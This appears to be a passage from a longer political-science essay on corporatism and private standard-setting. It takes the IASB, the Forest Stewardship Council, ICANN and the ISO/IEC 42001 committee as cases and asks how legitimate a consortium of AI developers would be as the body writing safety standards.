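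The word "corporatism" has an ugly history because several twentieth-century dictatorships organised society along corporatist lines. *Theories and Practices of Neocorporatism* (Streeck et al. 2005) distinguishes those regimes, which used organised groups to carry out a ruling party's wishes, from postwar European democracies, where the groups were more voluntary and governed some of their own affairs as long as they recognised the primacy of parliamentary democracy. In Austria, a well-known democratic example, employees and businesses belong by law to separate chambers, and from 1957 a joint commission brought labour, business and the government together over wages and prices.

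In 1985 the German sociologist Wolfgang Streeck and Schmitter described a related arrangement called private interest government. The state lets an association make and enforce rules for its own members, in the hope that their self-interest will serve a public purpose. For instance, a dairy association that inspects its members' milk protects both their shared reputation and the people who drink the milk. The state usually has to threaten to regulate directly, because otherwise members have too little reason to accept the association's discipline. The idea has some appeal in frontier AI, where one developer's accident could damage public trust in all the others.

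### Who gets left out

When a government consults only one association, anyone who disagrees with that association struggles to be heard. Newcomers suffer most, because the established members decide what the association presents as the whole industry's view. If ministers treated a consortium of large developers as the representative of the AI industry, they might not learn that a test which costs its members very little would put a small laboratory out of business.

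Many interests have no association at all. The American economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a looser safety test would save six developers $10 million each and cost 100 million people $1 each. The public would lose $100 million and the industry would gain $60 million. Each developer would still gain enough to pay for a lobbyist, but hardly anyone would spend an afternoon campaigning to save a dollar, especially since they would benefit equally if somebody else did the work. Olson concluded that large groups seldom organise unless they can compel people to join or offer benefits that only members receive.

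Trade unions partly overcame this problem with compulsory membership and benefits such as insurance. The future victims of an AI-assisted attack can't do the same, because nobody knows who they will be. Charitable donors can pay groups to speak for these victims, as they do in AI safety, but then the donors choose who speaks.

The leaders of organised groups may also stop representing their members. The sociologist Robert Michels argued in 1911 that officials in political parties and unions gain skills, information and control over internal communication that ordinary members can't match. Corporatism can make this worse by leaving members no rival organisation to join. The criticism has little force against a consortium of six companies, since each can easily watch and replace its own delegate, but more against a consumer association whose members may not know that it has a seat on a standards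 committee.

The political scientist Theodore Lowi made an American version of the complaint about parliaments in *The End of Liberalism* (1969). He argued that Congress passed vague statutes and left agencies to work out their content with organised groups. Congress therefore gives the decision away before the bargaining starts, whereas the parliament Grimm describes ratifies a bargain that others have finished. In either case, legislators may never have voted on the choice that matters, such as how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Lowi wanted statutes to contain clear standards and courts to strike down delegations that lacked them. This would be difficult in AI safety, because a legislature might have to rewrite a precise statutory test for every new generation of models.

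### Private lawmaking at home and abroad

The American lawyer Louis Jaffe examined the problem much earlier in *Law Making by Private Groups* (1937). Scott's *Regulating Private Legislation* (2008) places Jaffe among the legal realists, who attacked the belief that only the state makes law. Jaffe argued that associations and powerful contracting parties already governed other people, and that a statute giving such a group formal power often recognised power it had anyway.

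If private groups can make rules without a statute, a legislature doesn't remove their power by refusing to recognise it, which complicates the constitutional objection. A start-up whose cloud provider requires it to pass the consortium's test must still pass it, even if parliament ignores the test on principle. Formal recognition would at least let the legislature attach conditions, but it would also strengthen the consortium and make its rules harder for a later government to undo.

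In *Corporatism Goes Global* (2001), the political scientist Marina Ottaway extended the critique to international organisations, whose growing cooperation with transnational companies and non-governmental organisations she saw as a new form of corporatism. She doubted that this cooperation would make global decisions more democratic. Her examples included the United Nations Global Compact, which invites companies to commit to principles on matters such as human rights and labour. Austrian workers can identify the chamber that represents them, but no defined population elects the non-governmental organisations in a global partnership, and no world parliament can overrule what the partners agree.

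Such partnerships are now common enough to have a name, global public policy networks. Dobner's *On the Constitutionability of Global Public Policy Networks* describes these coalitions of governments, international organisations, civil society and private industry as increasingly influential in global policy. A partnership that includes civil society is probably better than one made up only of companies, but it still has to explain why it chose those groups and whom they represent.

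### The case for private participation

Critics of private rule-making often compare it with an idealised parliament. Scott points out that in many states ministers and others make most public legislative instruments, with little or no involvement by the legislature. He suggests comparing private rule-makers with public bureaucracies instead. The correction is fair and should reduce confidence that a government test for AI would have real public backing. But public bureaucracies still differ from private rule-makers, because a parliament can dismiss a minister or take back the power it delegated, even if it rarely does.

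Joshua Cohen and the American political scientist Joel Rogers offered a more ambitious defence in *Secondary Associations and Democratic Governance* (1992). They accepted that organised groups can distort democracy but denied that this is inevitable. Law and public money partly determine which groups exist, how broad their membership is and how well their leaders answer to members, so governments can change all three. A state could subsidise groups for people who would otherwise stay unorganised, and make official recognition depend on a broad membership and accountable leaders.

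In AI, a government might pay public-health and patients' groups to join a standards committee and hire their own testers. This would address much of what Olson and Michels described. It would also give the government influence over its critics, because a minister who funds a group can threaten to stop the money. And it needs a state willing to do this, which an international body can't count on.

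The German legal scholar Christian Joerges defends private participation, arguing that law can supervise it. He compares technical standard-setting with the European Union's food safety authority and argues that the private arrangement is more legitimate. He relies on research by the legal scholar Harm Schepel, who found that standards bodies around the world follow very similar procedures. A committee with a balance of interests drafts the standard and must reach consensus. The public can comment, and the committee must consider the comments. The body's wider membership then ratifies the text, again by consensus, and must review it periodically. Courts and public authorities remain in the background but can intervene.

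Joerges accepts that such governance doesn't satisfy Habermas's account of democracy, but argues that political processes outside the state can sometimes be legitimate anyway. Their legitimacy depends largely on their procedures. The imagined board of six developers has no balanced committee and no duty to answer comments, so Joerges's argument doesn't support it. A standards body that follows all of the procedures has a much stronger claim to legitimacy, but only if the groups on its committee have the money and knowledge to take part properly.

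Joerges also turns the constitutional objection against constitutional states, whose laws affect foreigners too. He wants law that obliges each state to take foreign concerns seriously and look for solutions both sides can accept. He calls this conflicts law, and returned to it in *Transnational Constitutionalism* (Joerges 2023). The objection is weaker here than it first seems, since the researcher in Nairobi has no vote in a foreign parliament either. But this only helps a private standards body if it gives the researcher more say than the parliament does, and a board made up of developers gives them none.

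### How well the label fits AI

Political scientists developed the idea of corporatism to describe wage bargaining. A consortium of AI developers that writes safety standards can look like a modern version of corporatism, but it is less similar to wage bargaining than it first appears.

| | Classical wage bargaining | A consortium of AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Broad organisations, in some countries with compulsory membership | A few companies that choose to join and can leave |
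| Interests | Organised labour faces employers | All members sell AI models |
| Pressure | Workers can strike and employers can lock them out | People at risk have no comparable threat |
| The state | A government that can legislate for the whole economy concerned | Often no government takes part, and none can legislate for every country affected |

The most important difference is that the AI consortium has no organised opponent. Unions and employers could make a deal at the expense of consumers, and critics often accused them of it, but at least two large groups with conflicting interests had to agree. Under the consortium, everyone except the developers is in the position of those consumers.

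Olson identified another source of restraint in classical corporatism in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). A union federation that covers most of a country's workers has a reason to moderate its wage demands, because its own members will pay much of the resulting price increases. AI developers would also suffer from a biological attack, through lost trust and stricter laws, but most of the harm would fall on other people. They therefore have less reason than a broad federation to consider all the harm a loose rule could cause.

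The consortium is less troubling than a corporatist bargain in one respect. If no government has promised it anything, parliament hasn't ratified a finished deal and remains free to legislate. The usual complaint about neo-corporatism, that the state has handed part of its authority to favoured groups, then doesn't apply. The remaining objection is to private power, because a few companies control something that others need and can set the terms of access. Jaffe describes this situation better than Schmitter does. It may be worse than corporatism for the people affected, since there is no minister whom voters could punish for signing an agreement.

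The constitutional objection also calls for a different remedy. Critics of a corporatist bargain usually want more groups included in the negotiations and a genuine vote in parliament. Adding one consumer representative to a board of six developers would achieve very little, because the companies could outvote the representative or leave. Someone outside the board would need the legal power to reject its rules.

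The corporatist label would fit much better if a government agreed not to legislate as long as developers followed their own test, or if it agreed to consult only their consortium. Demis Hassabis's proposal comes closer to this than a purely private consortium does, because the US government would back the testing body. That arrangement would still have no equivalent of the unions. The government might be the only participant with a strong reason to demand a stricter test, and it would depend on the developers for much of its information about the models.

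## Three older private rule-makers: accounting, forests and internet names

In accounting, an outside authority can legally reject private rules. The European Union requires listed companies to follow standards written by a private board in London, but it decides on each standard separately and has refused part of one. Forest certification and the internet's naming system rely more on controls inside the organisation. All three rule-makers have operated for more than twenty years, long enough to show what happens when a powerful party objects to a rule.

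### Accounting standards

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes rules on how companies calculate and report their profits, assets and debts. It replaced an older committee of accountancy bodies in 2001. No treaty or statute created it, and a private foundation runs it. The foundation's trustees choose the board members, mainly for their technical and professional experience. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards for most of their listed companies.

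The board normally publishes a draft, allows about four months for comments and discusses them in meetings that anyone may watch. It publishes the final standard with its reasons and the objections of any members who voted against. This is close to what the global administrative lawyers recommend. Outsiders can complain to the trustees about the procedure, but no independent tribunal reviews the content. The board also can't punish companies, unlike FINRA, the industry-funded body that disciplines American stockbrokers. Its standards get their force from national law and regulators.

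A 2002 regulation made the standards compulsory in the EU from 2005 for the group accounts of listed companies. Each new standard or amendment the board writes becomes binding only after the EU endorses it. A private advisory group assesses the text, the European Commission proposes whether to adopt it, and a committee of member states votes. Since 2008 the European Parliament and the Council have also been able to object. To be endorsed, a standard must give a true and fair view of a company's finances, serve the European public good and produce information that investors can understand and rely on.

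The first serious conflict concerned IAS 39, the standard on financial instruments such as loans, bonds and derivatives. European banks complained that it would make their profits look unstable, and in 2003 the French president, Jacques Chirac, took up their case with the European Commission. The dispute was mainly about two parts of the standard.

One part let companies value almost any financial asset or debt at its market price. The European Central Bank and banking supervisors had their own worry that trouble at a bank could raise its reported profit. Suppose a bank has issued €100 million of bonds, and their market price falls to €90 million because investors doubt that it can repay them. If the bank values its debts at market price, it appears to owe €10 million less and can report the difference as a gain. The other part restricted how banks could account for hedges (contracts that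 offset a risk) on large pools of customer deposits.

In November 2004 the Commission adopted IAS 39 without the market-price option for debts and without some of the hedging restrictions. The board narrowed the option in 2005, and the EU then accepted it. The two sides never settled the hedging dispute, and that exception was still in European law almost two decades later. Endorsement gave supervisors a way to correct a real flaw in every country that used the standard. It also gave the banks a second chance to win an argument they had lost before the board.

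In October 2008 the EU's power to reject standards worked as a threat. The prices of many securities had collapsed, and banks that valued them at market price had to report heavy losses. American rules let banks reclassify some of these securities in rare circumstances, but IAS 39 largely forbade it. European finance ministers demanded the same treatment, and the Commission prepared to change the rule without the board. On 13 October the board amended IAS 39 without publishing a draft or inviting comments, and it let companies backdate the change to 1 July. The Commission endorsed the amendment two days later. Deutsche Bank used it to avoid more than €800 million of write-downs in one quarter, and would otherwise have reported a pre-tax loss.

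The trustees had agreed to suspend the normal procedure, and there was a reasonable case for treating European and American banks alike. But investors, who depend on company accounts, had no chance to object. Buchanan and Keohane would count this departure from stated procedure against the board. The episode also complicates the constitutional objection, because elected governments got their way over a private board, but within days, without a parliamentary vote, and for the benefit of banks. The foundation later required three quarters of the trustees to approve any comment period shorter than 30 days.

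In 2009 the foundation gave public authorities a permanent role through a Monitoring Board. Its first members were the European Commission, Japan's financial regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and an international organisation of securities regulators. Planning began in 2007, so the board was not simply a response to the events of October 2008. The board approves the appointment of trustees and can ask the trustees and the IASB to consider an issue, but it cannot veto a standard. Authorities from Brazil, South Korea and China joined later. Most countries that use the standards still have no seat of their own. The American regulator has one, although American companies use different standards at home.

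Seats and vetoes don't show whose arguments influence a draft. *The New Global Rulers* (2011), by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, examines this influence at the IASB and two large bodies that write product standards. They surveyed companies in the United States and Europe about their attempts to influence international standards and how well these worked. Companies did better when the standards bodies in their own country gave them information early and presented a single position abroad. The size of a country's economy did not explain the results well.

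American companies had the advantage in accounting because the United States had one recognised private standard-setter, which worked closely with the IASB, while Europe had many national bodies and accounting traditions. In product standards, European companies had the advantage because each country had a central body connected to the international ones, whereas the United States had hundreds of competing organisations.

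Companies may misjudge their own influence, so these surveys are imperfect evidence. But national power doesn't easily explain the reversal, since the same countries appear on both sides. Early information matters because drafters have often settled the main questions before they invite comments. A comment period open to everyone may therefore still favour companies that heard about the proposal a year earlier. The surveys covered only businesses, so they can't show how well small investors or consumers did.

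### Forest certification

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) gives votes to groups that the accounting board only consults. Environmental groups, timber businesses and community organisations founded it in 1993, after governments failed to agree on a forest treaty. The FSC writes principles for responsible forest management, and auditors check whether forest owners and their customers follow its rules. Companies that pass may use its label. The FSC was a leading example in Bernstein and Cashore's theory of market-based legitimacy.

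Under FSC's *Statutes*, the members' general assembly is the highest authority. It has three chambers, for environmental, social and economic interests, and each holds a third of the vote. Every chamber is half Northern and half Southern, roughly according to how rich the members' countries are. This makes six sub-chambers, each with one sixth of the total vote. If a sub-chamber has *n* members of equal weight, each member's share of the total is:

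1/3 × 1/2 × 1/*n* = 1/(6*n*)

If 300 timber companies joined a Northern economic sub-chamber that already had 100 members, each member's share of the total vote would fall from 1/600 to 1/2400. The new members could outvote the existing ones inside the sub-chamber, but it would still hold only one sixth of the total vote, so recruiting more companies can't give the industry a larger share.

The calculation changes when a sub-chamber includes individuals as well as organisations. The individuals together hold 10 per cent of the sub-chamber's vote and the organisations share the other 90 per cent, a split that FSC also gives on its current membership page. In a sub-chamber with 100 organisations and 50 individuals, each organisation would hold about 1/667 of the total vote and each individual would hold 1/3000.

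A motion passes only if it wins two thirds of the overall vote and a majority in every chamber, as FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025* (2025) explains. Half of one chamber can therefore block a motion with only one sixth of the total vote. If the council's 12 directors, four from each chamber, cannot reach consensus, they need seven votes in favour, including at least two from each chamber.

The assembly in Bali in October 2022 tested these rules. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* accuses the timber industry of vetoing three reforms. Earthsight is a campaign group that has long criticised the council, but its figures can be used to check the accusation.

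| Rejected motion | Support overall | Support in the economic chamber | Would two thirds overall have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform the culture at headquarters | 52% | 29% | No |
| Make timber traceable through the supply chain | 74% | 46% | Yes |
| Require companies that advertise a supply-chain certificate to handle certified wood | 69% | 26% | Yes |

The economic chamber decided the outcome of the second and third motions, but the first would have failed anyway. The traceability motion would have passed if economic chamber members with less than 1.5 per cent of the total vote had changed sides.

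According to Earthsight, the social and environmental chambers used the same power to reject a proposal, supported by 73 per cent of the economic chamber, for a new way to expel members who denigrated the council. The meeting's most controversial decision concerned plantations. The council had refused to certify most plantations that replaced natural forest after 1994, and members moved this date to 2020. Supporters hoped that companies wanting certification would compensate communities they had harmed. Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, warned that the change would help companies that had cleared more than two million hectares in Indonesia. Yet 90 per cent of the environmental chamber voted for it. A chamber for environmental interests can disagree sharply with environmentalists outside it, some of whom had already left the council in protest.

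FSC (2025) reports that members considered 36 motions at their next assembly, in Panama in October 2025, and approved a roadmap for a digital system to track information and volumes of certified products. A roadmap is much less than the mandatory traceability that failed in 2022, but members were still discussing the issue after the veto delayed it.

Giving chambers equal weight also requires first deciding which interests deserve a chamber. Indigenous organisations can join the existing chambers, mostly the social one, and some members wanted a fourth chamber for them. FSC's *Amendments to Section 5.2 of the Rules of Procedure* (2025) proposed an exception to a ban on new motions during the assembly so that members could submit this one. The council does not list the fourth chamber among the motions that passed. If it had received equal weight, each existing chamber's share would have fallen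 from a third to a quarter. Each of those chambers had a veto, so any one of them could have blocked the change even if the other two wanted it.

People who live near a certified forest get no vote in the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) unless they join, and applicants need support from two existing members. Under its rules for the Panama assembly, observers could not speak in the debates or vote (FSC, 2025).

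Research on whether certification protects forests has produced mixed results. A 2015 study by Daniela Miteva, Colby Loucks and Subhrendu Pattanayak compared villages near certified logging areas in Indonesia with villages near similar uncertified ones between 2000 and 2008. It found that certification reduced deforestation by about five percentage points and also reduced air pollution. A 2018 study of Mexico by Allen Blackman, Leonard Goff and Marisol Rivera Planter found no measurable effect on deforestation. In 2024, Joeri Zwerts and colleagues reported results from camera traps in 14 logging areas in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, half of them certified. The cameras recorded mammals heavier than 100 kilograms 2.7 times as often in the certified areas. Researchers have difficulty separating the effect of the rules from differences between companies, because companies choose whether to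 seek certification and those that already manage their forests well can get it most cheaply.

The most damaging criticism concerns enforcement. A company that wants a certificate chooses and pays its own auditor, so a strict auditor risks losing customers. Carefully balanced voting on the text of a standard does little to stop an auditor from overlooking violations. According to Earthsight, members passed a motion in 2017 to investigate threats to the system's integrity, and a report that the council commissioned recognised the danger in having companies pay their own auditors. At a 2021 meeting, the council left the problem unresolved, citing the likely cost of reform and the risk that few companies would accept it.

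### Internet names

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the system that lets computers find a website by its name. ICANN has much more power over its users than the council has, because a website that left the common naming system would disappear for almost everyone, while a builder can still choose uncertified timber. It exercises this power mainly through contracts with the organisations that run endings such as .org, which pass conditions on to the companies that sell names.

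ICANN is a non-profit corporation in California, founded in 1998. Groups representing businesses, technical experts, civil society, individual users and governments develop its policies, and its board makes the final decisions. Governments mostly advise. Until 2016, however, ICANN performed some of its central functions under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which could in principle have given the work to another organisation.

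Other governments disliked one country having this role. *The crucial and contested global public good* describes the American decision to give it up as partly a response to criticism, and lists greater accountability among its main aims. The department announced its plan in March 2014 and refused to accept any replacement led by governments. After two years of negotiations, the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

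Without the contract, another body had to be able to restrain the board. ICANN's new bylaws gave that power to an Empowered Community of five groups, which represent internet address registries, organisations concerned with general endings such as .org, managers of country endings such as .uk, individual users, and governments. The community can reject the budget and strategic plans, block changes to the bylaws, and remove individual directors. It can also dismiss the whole board if four of the groups agree and no more than one objects.

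The ICANN community's powers are much harder to withdraw than an appeal that a private body offers voluntarily. The board cannot change the most important bylaws without the community's approval, and the community can enforce its rights in a California court. But the community consists of people with the time and interest to take part, and its powers mostly concern how ICANN runs itself rather than individual contracts.

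That gap mattered in November 2019, when the Internet Society, a non-profit, agreed to sell the registry that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. More than ten million websites and organisations, including many charities, used .org names. ICANN had removed the limit on .org prices a few months earlier, and charities feared that the new owner would charge more and do less to protect their speech. ICANN's board had to approve the change of control, but the Empowered Community had no vote on it.

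On 15 April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, who supervises non-profit corporations in the state, urged ICANN in a letter to reject the sale. The board refused its consent on 30 April. Its reasons included the registry's change from a non-profit to a profit-seeking owner and the $360 million of debt the registry would have to carry. The letter may not have decided the matter, because the board had already delayed its decision and faced strong public opposition. But unlike the charities, which could do little more than protest, Becerra could threaten legal action.

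ICANN was therefore still subject to a constitutional government after American stewardship ended, because it was a California corporation and a public official with legal powers over it could intervene. This protection was useful to a charity in Kenya with a .org name, but it was accidental. The charity had no vote in California, and another attorney general might have ignored the sale.

In *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (2021), the political scientists Jongen and Scholte measured ICANN's sociological legitimacy by asking how much confidence people had in the organisation. In 2018 and 2019 they interviewed 529 participants in internet governance: all 30 people who had served on ICANN's board from 2015 to 2018, 132 staff, 305 people from a random sample of those active in its policy work, and 62 people who worked on internet governance outside ICANN. A related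 survey covered 860 political and social leaders in six countries and in international organisations.

Confidence in ICANN generally fell with distance from its centre. On a scale from 0 to 4, staff averaged 3.11, board members 3.00, the wider community 2.45 and the informed outsiders 2.18. Almost half of the leaders did not know or did not answer, and the rest averaged 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 3. This put ICANN fifth among 14 global institutions, just ahead of the World Bank and the World Trade Organization and slightly above the Forest Stewardship Council, which scored 1.6. Jongen and Scholte did not survey the general public because they judged that too few people had heard of ICANN.

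They had expected groups with less influence to have less confidence in ICANN, but mostly did not find this. Average confidence was 2.72 among insiders from sub-Saharan Africa and 2.83 among those from East, Southeast and South Asia, compared with 2.42 among Europeans. ICANN has spent heavily on helping people from under-represented regions to participate, which may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that people who distrust ICANN don't attend its meetings. The leaders' survey gives some support to the second explanation, since leaders' average confidence was 1.27 in the Philippines and 1.29 in South Africa, but 1.93 in the United States.

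In a later article, *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, Jongen and Scholte (2022) found little connection between how unequal participants thought ICANN was and how legitimate they considered it. Participants may notice that some groups dominate and still prefer ICANN to the alternatives. The people surveyed had much more confidence in bodies with little government involvement than in the United Nations agency for telecommunications, so many of them may have feared a larger role for governments.

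### Why newer bodies make fewer democratic claims

ICANN and the Forest Stewardship Council both present broad participation as a main reason to accept their authority. In *Field Recognition and the State Prerogative*, Dingwerth (2017) argues that private standard-setters came to rely less on democratic claims, under which Dingwerth includes appeals to participation, transparency, accountability and open discussion. The qualitative study traces private sustainability standards from the 1990s onwards, using earlier case studies, the organisations' descriptions of themselves, and their reports to the ISEAL Alliance, an association of bodies that set such standards.

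When the Forest Stewardship Council introduced itself in 2016, it emphasised that its three chambers had equal rights. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, a newer scheme, introduced itself that year by mentioning seven sectors of the industry and more than 2,500 members, but said less about how they shared power. Studies had found that the roundtable struggled to represent everyone affected, so it had reason to emphasise the fast growth of certification instead.

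The first of Dingwerth's two explanations is that private regulation became familiar. The council had to justify a private group making rules for the world's forests, and it did so by pointing to its democratic procedures. Once people accepted that justification, newer schemes did not have to win the same argument. In 2004 the alliance adopted a code that required public consultation and prevented any one group from controlling decisions. Established schemes could then use democratic procedure to distinguish themselves from less credible rivals. Further codes in 2010 and 2012 dealt with measuring results and checking compliance, so participation became one requirement among several.

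The second explanation is that private standards spread into areas where governments had already agreed on goals. Dingwerth calls this the state prerogative. Two private organisations wrote the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a method for calculating emissions, while governments were setting climate targets under the Kyoto Protocol. The organisations did not have to justify limiting emissions, so they could rely mainly on their expertise in measuring them.

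The evidence is stronger for newcomers than for older organisations. The Marine Stewardship Council, an early scheme for fisheries, still wrote more about inclusion than many newer ones, which suggests that the change came partly from new bodies entering the field. Dingwerth calls the comparison between fields "very rough". Fair trade organisations don't fit the second explanation well, because they relied little on democratic claims even though no intergovernmental agreement backed them. A body that talks less about participation has not necessarily become less open.

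The state prerogative can make private standards easier to defend, because elected governments choose the goal and private experts work out how to reach it. But this defence works only if the goal is clear enough to limit the experts. A consortium of AI developers could present its own test for biological risk as a technical way of carrying out California's SB 53, which mentions industry best practices. But the statute does not set the test's threshold, so the developers would be choosing it themselves.

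## ISO/IEC 42001 and the international committee that wrote it

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private organisations in Geneva, published the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Their members are national standards bodies, one for each country, which can be government agencies or private institutes. No treaty or statute gives ISO or the IEC power over anyone. But they follow a detailed written procedure and have members across most of the world, so they come closer than any AI consortium to meeting the demands of those who defend private standards.

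### What a certificate covers

The standard describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routine checks through which an organisation runs its AI work. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and decide who is responsible for carrying it out. The organisation must then identify the risks of its AI systems, assess how they could affect individuals and society, and choose measures to reduce those risks. An annex lists 38 possible measures, on matters such as data quality and communicating about incidents, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. It must also audit its own work and correct what goes wrong.

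ISO doesn't certify companies. A company that wants a certificate hires an outside auditor, who reads its documents, interviews its staff and checks whether it follows its own policies. As in forest certification, the company pays the auditor.

The standard lets the company, not the auditor, decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose two developers test their models for help with biological weapons. One refuses to release a model that helps more than a textbook would, and the other tolerates much more help than that. Both could earn the certificate if they wrote down their thresholds, had managers approve them, ran the tests and acted on the results. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified, which was a finding about how the company manages AI and didn't show that any of its models was safe.

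There is a reasonable case for certifying the organisation anyway. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) draws on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards. Some of them pointed out that language models change constantly, so a certificate for a model might soon lose its value. The interviewees also reported that companies use few international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 among the exceptions. One reason for companies to get the certificate is that Microsoft's supplier programme accepts it as independent assurance.

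### From proposal to publication

SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and the IEC, wrote ISO/IEC 42001. According to ISO, the subcommittee was created in 2017, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. SC 42 now works under a new edition of the two organisations' procedural rules, the directives, which ISO (2026) told its members would take effect on 5 October 2026. Under the directives, a draft normally goes through five stages (ISO/IEC, 2026).

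1. Participating members, the countries that commit to active work in the committee, vote on whether to start the project. Two thirds of those voting must agree. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the countries in favour must also nominate experts.
2. The experts write a first draft in a working group.
3. National bodies comment on the draft for at least eight weeks. The committee must respond to every comment, and its chair decides whether there is consensus.
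4. All national bodies, including those outside the committee, vote on a revised draft over 12 weeks.
5. They vote again on the final text over six weeks. The committee can skip this vote if the previous draft passed and needs no technical changes.

According to BIS, India's standards bureau, individual experts help write the first draft, and each country then forms its position in a national committee that mirrors SC 42. Under the directives, national bodies are expected to take account of all the interests in their countries, so a consumer group's influence depends heavily on how its national committee works.

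Consensus means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue after a genuine attempt to reconcile views. It doesn't require unanimity. The committee's leaders judge whether an objection counts as this kind of opposition, and they can go ahead even if they fail to resolve it. An objector can appeal, but only to higher bodies within ISO and the IEC.

To pass the votes in stages four and five, a draft needs at least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members to be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast to be against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count. The table shows how these rules can change the result when 21 participating members vote for a draft and nine vote against it.

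| Other circumstances | In favour, among participating members | Against, among all votes counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else votes | 21 of 30 (70%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | Fails |
| Two of the nine opponents give no technical comments | 21 of 28 (75%) | 7 of 28 (25%) | Passes |
| Ten other national bodies vote in favour | 21 of 30 (70%) | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | Passes |

The second row matters most for AI safety. A country might oppose a standard because it would let companies impose too much risk on the public. That objection is political, and the country's vote counts only if it also gives a technical one. This requirement keeps trade rivalries out of the committee to some extent, but makes it harder to argue openly about how much risk is acceptable.

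### Who takes part

SC 42 has grown quickly. An archived ISO page shows 31 participating and 16 observing members in December 2020, and Roberts and Ziosi report 45 and 25. Each country has one vote, whatever its size.

Equal votes don't give countries equal influence. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported that richer countries send much larger delegations and that members from the Global South often abstain because they are less involved. If all 45 participating countries and no others voted, a draft would need 34 votes in favour. If 15 of them abstained, it would need only 23, just over half of the 45.

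A large technology company with offices in several countries can also place its staff on several national committees and so influence several votes. Unlike the Forest Stewardship Council, ISO doesn't weight votes by interest, so its voting rule can't correct for this. One interviewee said these companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

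It is hard to tell how far companies dominate SC 42, because very little public data shows who proposes and drafts standards. Interviews can show that a company places people on several committees but not how often this changes a standard. A register of the experts' employers would make it much easier to check claims that companies dominate the committee.

The finished standards are also hard to access. ISO and the IEC fund themselves partly by selling them, and a copy of ISO/IEC 42001 costs around 200 Swiss francs. Any company that wants a certificate can afford this, but a patients' group that wanted to follow a dozen AI standards might have to spend more than 2,000 francs to read them. The committee's working documents require a user account. Buchanan and Keohane thought outsiders should be able to get the information they need without unreasonable expense, and this arrangement meets that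 requirement poorly.

### Why trade law gives the committee's standards extra weight

Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base technical regulations on international standards, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective, such as protecting human health. A regulation that follows an international standard for such an objective is also presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, so following the standard is the safer legal choice. Roberts and Ziosi note, however, that the exceptions are broad and that national rules diverge in practice.

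The agreement doesn't list the organisations whose standards qualify. In 2000 the committee of governments that oversees it adopted six principles for developing international standards:

- transparency
- openness
- impartiality and consensus
- effectiveness and relevance
- coherence
- a development dimension, which means taking account of the difficulties developing countries face in taking part

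The principles became important in US–Tuna II, a dispute over American rules for "dolphin-safe" labels. The United States refused the label to tuna caught by deliberately encircling dolphins with nets. Mexico wanted the label to follow the definition in a regional conservation agreement, which permitted this method if no dolphin died or was seriously injured. In 2012 the Appellate Body relied on the 2000 principles to rule that the regional definition was not an international standard under Article 2.4, because countries could join the agreement only by invitation and the existing parties had to agree on whom to invite. Mexico failed to persuade the judges that the invitation was a formality. The United States lost another part of the case because its rules discriminated against Mexican tuna.

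A consortium of six AI developers that chose its own members would probably fail the same test. SC 42 would probably pass it, since any country's standards body can apply to join. But this kind of openness concerns only who may join, so a country that abstains for lack of staff still counts as a member.

Trade law probably has less effect on AI than this suggests. The agreement covers goods, but a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, and the separate agreement on services has weaker rules on standards. Article 2.4 applies to rules about products and how companies make them, so a general standard on running an organisation fits awkwardly. The Appellate Body lost the ability to hear new appeals in December 2019, which made it easier for a losing government to avoid a final ruling. For now, a customer such as Microsoft can put more pressure on an AI company to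 follow ISO/IEC 42001 than a trade tribunal can.

### Should a formal committee set frontier standards?

Roberts and Ziosi argue that bodies such as ISO should write standards for well-established "trailing-edge" problems and leave "leading-edge" ones to others. One reason is that ISO standards take between 18 and 36 months to develop. The new directives let ISO cancel most projects that haven't reached approval within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. For a standard that goes through every stage, the minimum periods for votes and comments alone add up to 34 weeks, in which time a developer might release several models.

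The second reason is that formal bodies are used to settling technical disagreements, while AI standards often involve disagreements about values. Roberts and Ziosi's main example is fairness in language models. One ISO/IEC report treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy, which avoids having to define fairness. National laws also conflict. Under an American rule of thumb, a hiring process is suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate, but one interviewee said a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom.

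They rejected replacing ISO with newer organisations, as happened when the Internet Engineering Task Force became the main source of internet standards. Internet companies needed common standards for their products to work together, but an AI company can sell a model without agreeing on a safety test with anyone, so it has less reason to support a demanding standard unless someone pressures it. They also rejected relying on faster ISO procedures, which would weaken scrutiny and still take longer than an industry consortium does.

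Their solution is for SC 42 to write general standards on how to manage and evaluate AI, and for more agile organisations to write the detailed tests. For instance, an ISO standard could require a developer to evaluate its model, and the developer could use a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an engineering consortium.

This division of expertise is sensible, but it makes the legitimacy problem worse. A broad international vote would approve the general standard, while a much smaller group would choose the passing score. Roberts and Ziosi recommend grants for academics and participants from the Global South, which would help them take part in the formal committee but wouldn't give them a say in a consortium's tests.

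Their argument may also not apply equally to every frontier risk. They warn that the single case of fairness doesn't represent all of AI governance. Governments disagree less about whether to prevent biological attacks than about what makes hiring fair, so they might agree on a general goal sooner, even if the exact threshold remained hard to agree on.

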